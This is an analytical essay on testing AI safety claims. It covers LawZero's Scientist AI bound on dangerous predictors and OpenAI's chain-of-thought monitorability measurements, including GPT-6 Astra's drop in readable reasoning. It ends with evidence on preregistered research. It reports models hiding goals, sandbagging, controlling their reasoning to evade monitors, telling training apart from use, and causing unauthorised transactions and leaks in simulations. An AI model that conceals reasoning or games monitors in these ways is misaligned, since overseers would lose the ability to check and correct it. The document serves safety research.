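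LawZero has described the new result to the public in stronger and weaker terms. Its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. In its article for general readers, LawZero writes that the training "does not produce a schemer", which is an absolute claim if taken literally, though it adds that the assumptions would benefit from empirical testing. *AI Safety* (2026), a September paper, is more modest and treats Scientist AI as one component that works best alongside partly independent controls.

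### What the theorem bounds

The designers first choose a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare the odds of H when the Predictor operates behind its guardrail with the odds when the system withholds every answer. A Predictor is *dangerous* if operating it this way raises the logarithm of the odds by more than a threshold, A_safe, which the designers also choose. As an invented example, suppose the odds of H are 1 to 1,000 when the system withholds every answer, and the designers will tolerate a doubling, so A_safe is the logarithm of 2. A Predictor is then dangerous if it raises the odds above 2 to 1,000. The odds here are the ones the Bayesian posterior would give, which may differ from the true odds.

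The training loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and it is zero only if they match. Bengio and colleagues divide the range of losses into narrow intervals of equal width, called *loss bands*. Two Predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate overall, but one may make scattered mistakes about the weather while the other underestimates the harms that the guardrail has to catch.

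Training starts from a network with random settings. Imagine all the Predictors that this random start could produce, sorted into their loss bands. Some fraction of the Predictors in each band will be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad limits how much worse training can make things. In every band, and at every step of training, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times the fraction in the same band at the start. Theorem 5.26 then states that

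probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In the proof, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that training lands in the band multiplied by the dangerous fraction there. By the definition of C_bad, that fraction is at most C_bad times the starting fraction, and the starting fraction is at most R_shell. Each band therefore contributes at most C_bad × R_shell multiplied by the probability of landing in it. Since these probabilities add up to 1, the total is at most C_bad × R_shell.

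As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two bands, C_bad is 10, and the dangerous fraction at the start is 1 in a million in the first band and 0.4 in a million in the second. If training lands in the first band 30 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 in a million. The theorem's limit is 10 in a million because it applies the larger fraction to both bands.

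The authors describe the theorem as algebraic once the reader grants their requirement that C_bad exists. That requirement is weak because some finite C_bad always exists if there are finitely many bands and, as the authors assume, training never reaches a Predictor that the random start could not have produced. But C_bad might be a million. If R_shell were one in a million, the theorem would then limit the probability to at most 1, which is true of every probability. The safety argument therefore depends entirely on how small C_bad and R_shell are, and the authors acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

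### Why the authors expect both quantities to be small

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms a hundred users. For this to happen, the guardrail must wrongly approve about 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

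Most of the improbability in the example comes from treating errors as independent, although Bengio and colleagues call the 1 per cent illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. Errors with a common cause are not independent. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of slow emotional manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies because of that single mistake. If one Predictor in a million has such a blind spot, the dangerous fraction is at least about one in a million, however many replies the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues recognise in an appendix that the rarity of dangerous Predictors can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

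For C_bad, they argue that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible for a network that would need an elaborate plan to cause harm. It is less convincing for blind spots, because training teaches a network general rules, and a flawed rule tends to produce the same mistake in many cases. A trained network may make fewer errors than a random one, but its errors may be more systematic. If so, even among equally inaccurate Predictors, trained ones could be dangerous more often than random ones, without any training signal that rewards harm.

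Some researchers worry that a capable network will conceal what it knows and give plausible explanations while pursuing a hidden goal. Scientist AI's proponents reply that the system has to state its reasoning in sentences whose probabilities feed into the answer, so a hidden goal must either appear in those explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. They admit that this check might miss knowledge the network cannot put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem.

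They also list assumptions about the posterior itself. The guardrail examines one answer at a time, but small harms can accumulate. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the guardrail blocks only increases of 0.05 or more. If the effects add up, a thousand answers would raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. They therefore need a separate assumption that the posterior would remain safe over a whole deployment. If this assumption is false, Predictors very close to the posterior will probably be dangerous too. R_shell could then be near 1, and the theorem would limit almost nothing. Choosing H is also difficult, and they concede that specifying harm well enough to withstand a system trying to get around the definition would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

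### Searching the loss bands for dangerous Predictors

Remark 5.29 in the 2026 paper outlines how to refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many networks with random settings and do many independent training runs to learn which losses each process produces. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim. Bengio and colleagues add that finding none cannot by itself certify safety.

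A hypothetical example shows how large this asymmetry is. Suppose an advocate claims that R_shell is one in a million, and testers examine 10,000 randomly chosen Predictors from one band without finding a dangerous one. They can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the dangerous fraction in that band is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the claimed value. To support the claim, they would need about three million samples with no dangerous Predictors found. If they recognise only half of the dangerous Predictors, they would need about six million.

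| True dangerous fraction in the band | Chance that 10,000 samples are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (as claimed) | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

A clean result would therefore practically rule out a fraction of 1 in 1,000, but it would hardly distinguish the claimed fraction from one ten times as large. R_shell is the largest fraction in any band, so even three million clean samples from one band would not test the others.

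A bad result is much more informative. If the claim of one in a million is true, 10,000 random samples will include at least one dangerous Predictor about 1 per cent of the time, and at least two only about once in 20,000 such experiments. An advocate who had named that figure could agree beforehand that two dangerous Predictors would refute it. But the paper does not propose a value for R_shell, specify how many Predictors count as "many", set a date for the search or name an adjudicator.

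The search also has practical problems. Random networks almost never give accurate answers, so almost none will fall in the low-loss bands where training ends. The authors suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics to sample these rare regions. Sampling trained Predictors is simpler but expensive, because each independent sample requires a complete training run. Nobody will train a large model 10,000 times, so testers will have to use small ones.

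Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, also produces different evidence from random sampling. A tester might construct ten dangerous Predictors in a band, but we would learn little about what fraction of the band is dangerous without knowing how many harmless ones it contains. An advocate could fairly dismiss the ten as artificial. The two sides would need to agree on a sampling method beforehand to prevent a dispute about this.

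### What an advocate could blame for a bad result

Suppose testers train 1,000 small Predictors and find that 20 are dangerous. An advocate could maintain that R_shell is still tiny and that C_bad is large. This might be correct, since the theorem separates the two and tests on trained Predictors measure only their combined effect. But developers will deploy trained Predictors, so users face the same danger whichever factor was underestimated. A better commitment would state a limit on the fraction of trained Predictors that are dangerous, such as 1 in 1,000. Finding 20 would then count against the claim regardless of which factor was responsible.

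The appendix to the 2026 paper describes a way to test C_bad separately. Researchers would compare Predictors in the same loss band and check whether quantities that affect training, such as gradients, predict which ones belong to an approximate dangerous group. If they do, training may be able to concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident. This test could show designers what to repair, but it too has no threshold for how strong the relationship must be.

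An advocate could also blame the data, for example because the sorting software recorded opinions as facts, or blame the training because somebody let information about consequences into it. Logic alone cannot rule out either excuse, but people can examine both premises before the test. Auditors could check a random sample of records and agree on a tolerable error rate. They could also read the training code to confirm that neither the loss nor the choice of saved versions depends on the effects of answers. The paper also gives a stricter, mathematical version of consequence-invariance, which requires training to treat futures the same way if they looked equally likely beforehand. It describes this version as difficult to test from a system's behaviour, so an advocate could easily blame this premise later.

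The designers' freedom to choose H and A_safe also makes the safety claim easier to protect from refutation. If testers find dangerous Predictors, an advocate could decide that the threshold was too strict and raise A_safe so that fewer Predictors count as dangerous. H, A_safe and the width of the loss bands should all be fixed before anyone runs the search.

The reliance on the posterior is a harder problem. To show that a Predictor is dangerous, testers have to show what the posterior would predict about deploying it, and nobody can calculate the posterior. The best available substitute is likely to be another trained Predictor, which may have the same blind spot. Even after a real disaster, an advocate could say that the posterior would not have foreseen it, so the Predictor was never dangerous in the defined sense. Bengio and colleagues judge safety by the posterior because training aims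 for it too, which reduces the question of how the Predictor will behave after release to how closely training approaches its target. They say that whether the posterior would recognise the relevant hazards is a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

Researchers could avoid the problem by running the protocol in an artificial world small enough for them to calculate the posterior exactly. The paper describes a possible starting point, in which a number goes up or down by one at each step and the Predictor's published forecast affects the direction. The authors show that a Predictor with the symmetry they want cannot steer the number from both sides towards a chosen target other than zero, though it could steer it towards zero. Testers could train many small Predictors in such a world and count how many learn to steer. A low count would reveal little about a system that reasons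 about human affairs, but nobody could dismiss a high count on the grounds that the posterior is unknown.

### The evidence so far

LawZero's *Research* lists no experimental results from a Scientist AI prototype, but it also omits the 2026 safety paper, so it may be missing such results. Its one experimental entry concerns existing LLMs with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while the model processed a chosen sentence, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise. All the models could readily learn to identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

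Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training and sometimes add noise when using it, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use these differences to recognise that it is being trained. The experiment does not test Scientist AI, but it suggests that anyone searching for dangerous Predictors should ask whether the networks could distinguish the search from ordinary use.

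More results may follow. In September 2026, LawZero secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team and computing infrastructure, among other things.

Researchers can test some of the assumptions with little effort before anyone attempts the full protocol. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving a Predictor pairs of otherwise identical queries, one asking whether a claim is true and the other whether somebody made it. They also suggest checking that its answers stay the same when testers paraphrase or translate a statement. A Predictor that gave a popular falsehood a high probability merely because many people repeat it would fail the first test. That failure would undermine the argument that the system explains human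 text without imitating it, even if the Predictor had done nothing dangerous.

The paper also proposes an experiment with existing models. A true Scientist AI would not start from an LLM, but researchers could continue training an existing LLM with the new objective and the sorted data. According to the paper, the results could serve as evidence of Scientist AI's advantages in safety and reasoning. If the modified LLM deceives its testers, however, an advocate could say that it learned to deceive during its original training and was never a proper Scientist AI. Its authors should therefore decide before the experiment whether such a model counts as a Scientist AI and, if it does, how much a failure would lower their confidence in the approach.

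## Readable reasoning: a claimed safety advantage and the measurements that followed

Scientist AI exists mostly as a design, but researchers can already test a safety claim about reasoning models, which are in everyday use. A *reasoning model* is an LLM that writes out its working in ordinary language, called the *chain of thought*, before it answers. The claim is that people can check such a model more easily than one that works through hard problems in hidden states, internal numbers that nobody can read directly.

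### Why researchers expected readable reasoning

The idea grew out of the discovery in 2021 and 2022 that LLMs give better answers when asked to think aloud first. At that stage the reasoning was weak evidence about what drove a model's behaviour, because developers trained it, like everything else the model wrote, to look helpful and harmless. Developers of reasoning models instead reward the final answer and mostly leave the reasoning alone, so training gives a model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company saw the value of this for monitoring while developing its first reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make the text presentable.

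In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere set out in full the argument that a model has to write its reasoning down on hard tasks (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or fragment of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a calculation with more steps than the layers allow can continue only if the model writes something and reads it back. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has 60 layers and needs five for each step of a problem. It can take at most 12 steps without writing, so it must write down some of its reasoning to solve a problem with 100 steps.

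People can usually understand that trace because models learn from human text to use words much as humans do. Korbak and colleagues used the term "externalized reasoning property" for the claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can read it by default. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they trusted this tendency less because nothing forces a model to keep doing it. They also warned that even on a hard task, the written reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stayed hidden.

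Korbak and colleagues named four developments that could make reasoning harder to monitor. Developers might scale up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, until the reasoning drifted from ordinary English. They might train the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive. Training the answers to please people might also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. Finally, developers might adopt architectures that allow long reasoning in hidden states. The researchers also listed as limitations that models might become able to do more complex reasoning without text, and that models aware of their situation might learn to conceal their reasoning.

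Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and to publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also asked developers to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. The researchers did not specify how far it would have to fall, and wrote that it was unclear what level would be enough for safety in a given domain.

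### What OpenAI measured before Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each one, a second model, the monitor, reads what the tested model wrote or did and answers a question about it. In some tests, researchers add a hint to a problem and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In others, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor predicts something that researchers can verify, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

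*Monitoring Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the suite by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a score called g-mean². In its basic form, the score is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

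In the first results, most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and in almost every test, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Scores tended to rise as models reasoned for longer. Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, average monitorability rose at first and then changed little. But in tests where a hint gave away the answer, the model's reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability dropped.

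OpenAI also trained a family of models that differed by up to a factor of 100 in the computing power used for pretraining, the initial training to predict text. At similar capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model uses more computing power per answer and can be slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of the pattern. Still, this result and the decline on hinted problems suggested that a model able to solve problems with less written reasoning would give a monitor less to read.

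In March 2026, OpenAI began to report a second measure, *controllability*, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can't do this may also be unable to disguise its reasoning. In *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, The Decoder reported scores of 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking for reasoning 10,000 characters long. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word several times, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability by a factor of more than ten. OpenAI found low controllability reassuring, and titled its announcement *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

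The following month, OpenAI released part of its evaluation suite for others to use. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added results for four earlier models to existing system cards and promised, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, to report monitorability in future cards for as long as it remained an important layer of the company's safety strategy. The promise would therefore lapse if OpenAI stopped relying on readable reasoning, which is when outsiders would most want to see the figures.

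Guan and colleagues also changed a scoring rule after seeing a bad result. In a test of whether models deliberately answer badly, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. The researchers had sampled each problem 30 times with a change to the prompt and 30 times without it, and kept every problem on which the target behaviour was more frequent with the change. If the change has no real effect, about half the problems pass this rule by luck, and the monitor then fails to detect an influence that doesn't exist. Under the new rule, the researchers use 60 per cent of the samples to check whether an effect is large enough to be credible, and calculate the score from the rest. Only about one in forty problems without a real effect should pass this check. Too few problems remained after about step 600 to report a score under the new rule, so the apparent drop disappeared.

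The statistical argument for the new rule is sound, and the researchers' inspection of individual answers supported it. But the change favoured the claim, and people with a stake in the claim made it after seeing the data. To their credit, they explained the change publicly and released the code, and OpenAI later used the same method in a system card that reported much worse results.

### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

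On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model and the first to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the reasoning and a monitor that read everything both did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only actions and answers did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Reading the reasoning was still substantially more informative than reading only actions and answers.

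Most of the decrease occurred because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning often left out evidence that the monitor needed, and was more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, much of the gap closed, except on two tests. In one, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

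The size of the decrease therefore depends on what the comparison holds constant. At the same medium effort setting, Astra scored lower in almost every test, but at equal lengths the difference was often small. Users choose a setting, not a length, so the comparison at the same setting is closer to what a monitor would face in practice. The equal-length comparison is more useful for finding the cause. Both comparisons also assume that the monitor can follow each model's reasoning equally well, but the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which may follow its own reasoning more easily than Astra's.

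Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the tasks models can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, measured a smaller increase on chains of simple arithmetic, where Astra's limit was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

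Controllability also rose sharply. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figures are not comparable because they came from longer texts, which are harder to control. Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, reversing the earlier effect of training. When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed to write down.

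OpenAI released Astra because other tests indicated that it respected safety and security restrictions more often. In simulated workplaces, for example, 3.4 per cent of Astra's runs led to an unauthorised transaction, a data leak or another harmful outcome, against 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks provides weaker evidence. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, but OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. A monitor may raise fewer flags when it has less to read, even if the model behaves no better.

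### The dispute over the cause

Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had been OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work in new situations. He said the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which developers have to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. At a press briefing reported in The Deep View's *Why Astra's opacity problem could force a pause*, he described the loss as largely a general consequence of increasing intelligence.

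Others suspected Astra's architecture, which press reports describe as a *looped transformer*, a model that passes information through the same layers more than once. In the earlier example, running the 60 layers twice would let the model take 24 steps instead of 12 before it had to write anything. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calling Astra's apparent ability to solve hard competition mathematics without writing "extremely concerning". Pachocki, one of Greenblatt's co-authors on the 2025 paper, replied that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" started by confused reporting.

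Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, thought people were making too much of looping. He pointed out that a small open model that runs 22 layers twice is much like one with 44 layers. This is a fair answer to anyone who considers looping a wholly new kind of hidden thought, but 44 layers also allow more unwritten steps than 22. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a different concern among several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it much further, whatever its effect on Astra.

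OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. The technology news site The Stack presented this as a broader claim, that the changes had not caused the fall in monitorability. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question with their own models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that relatively few openly available looped models reason well enough for such a study.

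In November, OpenAI researchers published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026), which separated some of the causes. They examined controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning as proxies for monitorability. Some architectural changes and better text prediction after pretraining improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. The results therefore give some support to capability, architecture and training as causes, though of different parts of the problem. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

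They called both proxies imperfect, and controllability may be the weaker of the two. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied whether greater control makes reasoning less useful to a monitor. Controllability also doesn't simply rise with capability. The highest score in the March study, 36.1 per cent, went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already an old model.

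The evidence on unwritten reasoning is more consistent. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further results linking better text prediction to more capability without written reasoning, and asked all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. This is compatible with the results draganover collected, because a model can depend heavily on what it writes and still need to write less often.

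What developers can do about the loss of readable reasoning depends on its cause. If readable reasoning disappears as models become more capable, every developer that builds better models will lose it. If the loss comes mainly from training or architecture, developers can choose differently. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, which improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. However, particular kinds of training had caused the loss in those models, so it is uncertain whether the method would restore what a model like Astra loses because it needs to write less.

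### What the claim committed anyone to

Korbak and colleagues did well at naming failure conditions in advance. Their paper contains some version of each of Pachocki's three causes, although it lists the best-supported one, reasoning without text, among the limitations rather than the four main developments. But the warnings cover many of the ways developers improve models, including more reinforcement learning, new architectures and better hidden reasoning, so almost any loss of readability would have matched one of them. Korbak and colleagues would deserve more credit if they had predicted which development would come first or how much monitorability would fall.

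Nobody set a score at which confidence should drop, though OpenAI's suite produced scores that could have been used this way. After the decrease, OpenAI wrote in the Astra system card that it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so readers cannot tell how close Astra is to it or whether the next model will cross it.

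The phrase "sufficiently difficult tasks" also makes the claim easy to defend against counterexamples. If a model solves a hard mathematical problem without written reasoning, an advocate can reply that the problem was not difficult enough. That might be true, because any fixed number of layers and loops limits how many steps a model can take without writing. But the safety argument requires dangerous tasks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, to be among the tasks that need written reasoning. An advocate could have listed such tasks in 2025 and agreed to lose confidence in the claim if a model completed them without it.

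There was no independent adjudicator either. OpenAI built the model, designed most of the tests, supplied the monitor and decided on the release. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, contributed evaluations, but neither was responsible for deciding whether monitorability had fallen too far. According to TNW, OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

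OpenAI's stated beliefs changed. In March it was reassured by how little control models had over their reasoning, but by November its researchers expected monitoring to become harder. Nobody had put a probability on the claim beforehand, so the size of the change is unknown. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involves tools, and began investigating alternatives such as monitors that read a network's internal activity. It had published its tests and its promise to report before the bad result arrived. This helped, because OpenAI and its critics agreed that monitorability had fallen and could argue about the cause and the response.

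The decrease does not refute the claim that readable reasoning is easier to monitor than hidden reasoning. Monitors still did better when they could read the reasoning, and Astra was harder to check mainly where it wrote less, as expected if the claim is true. A model that reasons in hidden states but is as easy to monitor as a similarly capable model with readable reasoning would be evidence against the claim. The Astra result does weaken the expectation that the most capable models will continue to write their reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues had warned against relying on that expectation, but anyone who favours the paradigm because it will keep advanced AI easy to check has to assume it will hold.

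Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* comes closer to a tripwire. It asks companies to publish which kinds of architecture they think could degrade monitorability, how they would identify them, and what test results would clear them. It suggests using opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through readable text. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that people can assess this from a system's design, training plan and intended use before training begins, so the developer cannot adjust the assessment to suit the results. Redwood presents this measure as a complement to tests of monitorability and unwritten reasoning, which would still be necessary because better pretraining can increase what a model does within the same depth.

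## What studies of preregistered research show about keeping to a plan

When OpenAI's researchers changed a scoring rule after a monitorability test gave a bad result, they had good statistical reasons, but outsiders could not tell whether they would have made the same change after a good result. Researchers in medicine and psychology have faced this problem for much longer. Many of them now preregister their studies, and others have compared those plans with what was published. These comparisons suggest how much results change when researchers commit to a plan in advance, and how often they then depart from it.

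### Results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements in adults, and each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. The primary outcome, which is the result a trial mainly exists to measure, had to be cardiovascular risk, disease or death. The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015) reports that the treatment had a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

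ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, requires researchers to state a trial's primary and secondary outcomes when they register it. Before it opened, a team that found no effect on heart attacks could more easily present strokes or blood pressure as the main result. By the usual statistical standard, a treatment that does nothing has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to affect any one outcome. If a team measures ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 40 per cent.

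Of the explanations that Kaplan and Irvin evaluated, registration had the strongest association with the decline. They did not think that a fall in industry sponsorship or more comparisons with active treatments could easily explain it. A failure to publish disappointing trials could not easily explain it either, since the BMJ (2015) reported that 88 per cent of the trials were published. But registration reached the whole field at about the same time, while other things were also changing. For example, if ordinary care for heart patients had improved, new treatments would have had less to add. Irvin told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Trial Transparency* (2015), that nobody knew whether trials for cancer or diabetes had changed in the same way, but that it would not be surprising if they had.

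Some psychology journals go further than registration. In a *registered report*, before anyone collects data, reviewers assess the study's plan and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers, but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

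Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and they may do so more often for hypotheses they doubt, which could explain part of the difference. But the 96 per cent is hard to believe even without this comparison. If every hypothesis had been true, and every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, only 80 per cent of the papers would have reported support. There is similar evidence from a 2015 project, cited in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported significant results, compared with 36 per cent of the repeats. Selection was therefore almost certainly distorting the ordinary literature, although we cannot tell from these comparisons how much of that distortion registration removes.

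None of these studies randomly assigned some researchers to register their plans and others not to, which would be a better test. The same limit applies to comparisons between ways of registering. *Response to Colada 120*, written by the team behind a large audit of preregistered studies, accepts that the team's data cannot support strong causal claims about whether one registration form produces better plans than another.

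In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86 per cent of four laboratories' attempts to replicate their 16 new findings had succeeded. They credited the laboratories' use of large samples, preregistration and other careful practices. Jessica (2023), in the statistics blog post *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, objected that the study's design could not show that these practices caused the high replication rate. She also described a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, who found three ways in which the paper's measure of replicability differed from earlier ones.

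The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because it wrongly stated that the researchers had preregistered the analyses behind its main claim. They had registered the individual experiments, but not the measures and analyses they used to draw a conclusion about careful research in general. The researchers, who included prominent advocates of preregistration, accepted that this statement was wrong but disputed the journal's other concerns. A group testing a paradigm could easily make the same mistake by registering every test of its predictor but not how it will combine the results into a conclusion about predictors in general.

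### How often researchers depart from their plans

Registering a plan does little to make researchers follow it unless somebody compares the plan with the published paper. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and judged that 58 had discrepancies that needed a letter of correction. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes in their plans and added about five undeclared new outcomes. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against such discrepancies, but they published only 23 of the 58 letters.

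Audits in other fields have found similar problems. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, collects the following results.

| Field | Sample | Share with at least one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (lower estimate) | 98 studies | 59% |
| Psychology (higher estimate) | 27 studies | 93% |
| Neuroscience | 92 articles | 84% |
| Exercise trials for cancer patients | 31 trials | 87% |
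| Gambling research | 20 studies | 65% (undisclosed deviations only) |
| Mainly clinical trials | 1,113 trials | 41–75% (changed outcomes only) |

The average across the audits is about three-quarters, but they did not count the same things. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes the audit with the highest figure, which covered 23 papers in one journal. The deviations ranged from inconsistent terminology to after-the-fact changes in the statistical analysis. Inconsistent terminology may be harmless, but it is more worrying that only one of the 23 papers fully disclosed its deviations. *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton's guide to reporting deviations, argues that registration can still be valuable when researchers depart from a plan, as long as they document this well. It adds that most deviations in psychology are reported unsystematically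 or not at all.

The Association for Psychological Science also describes an audit of 459 preregistered studies, in which more than half of the articles left out registered hypotheses or added new ones. Leaving out a prediction can make a safety claim look much stronger than it is. In the earlier example, a clean result on the demanding test raised a researcher's confidence from 70 to 88 per cent, because an unsafe paradigm would pass only 30 per cent of the time. If a group registers three such tests, all independent, and reports just one clean result, an unsafe paradigm would produce at least one clean result about 66 per cent of the time. A reader who knows about the selection should then be only 78 per cent confident. With ten tests to choose from, that figure falls to about 71 per cent.

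A low rate of deviation can also be misleading, because a vague plan is easy to follow. For example, a developer who registers the prediction that its model "will behave safely" is unlikely to deviate from it. *Preregistration Effectiveness Preregistration Live*, the registered plan for an audit of psychology papers, notes that earlier studies had looked either at how strict the plans were or at whether people kept to them, but not at both. One of those studies found that plans generally left some important choices open.

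### Whether an adjustable plan still controls error

Advocates of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison". Rubin argues that this flexibility defeats the purpose of preregistration. He is responding mainly to Lakens, who justifies registration with Mayo's idea of a severe test. Lakens argues that a registered plan lets others judge how likely a test was to catch a false claim, because they can see whether the researchers made choices that favoured a particular result.

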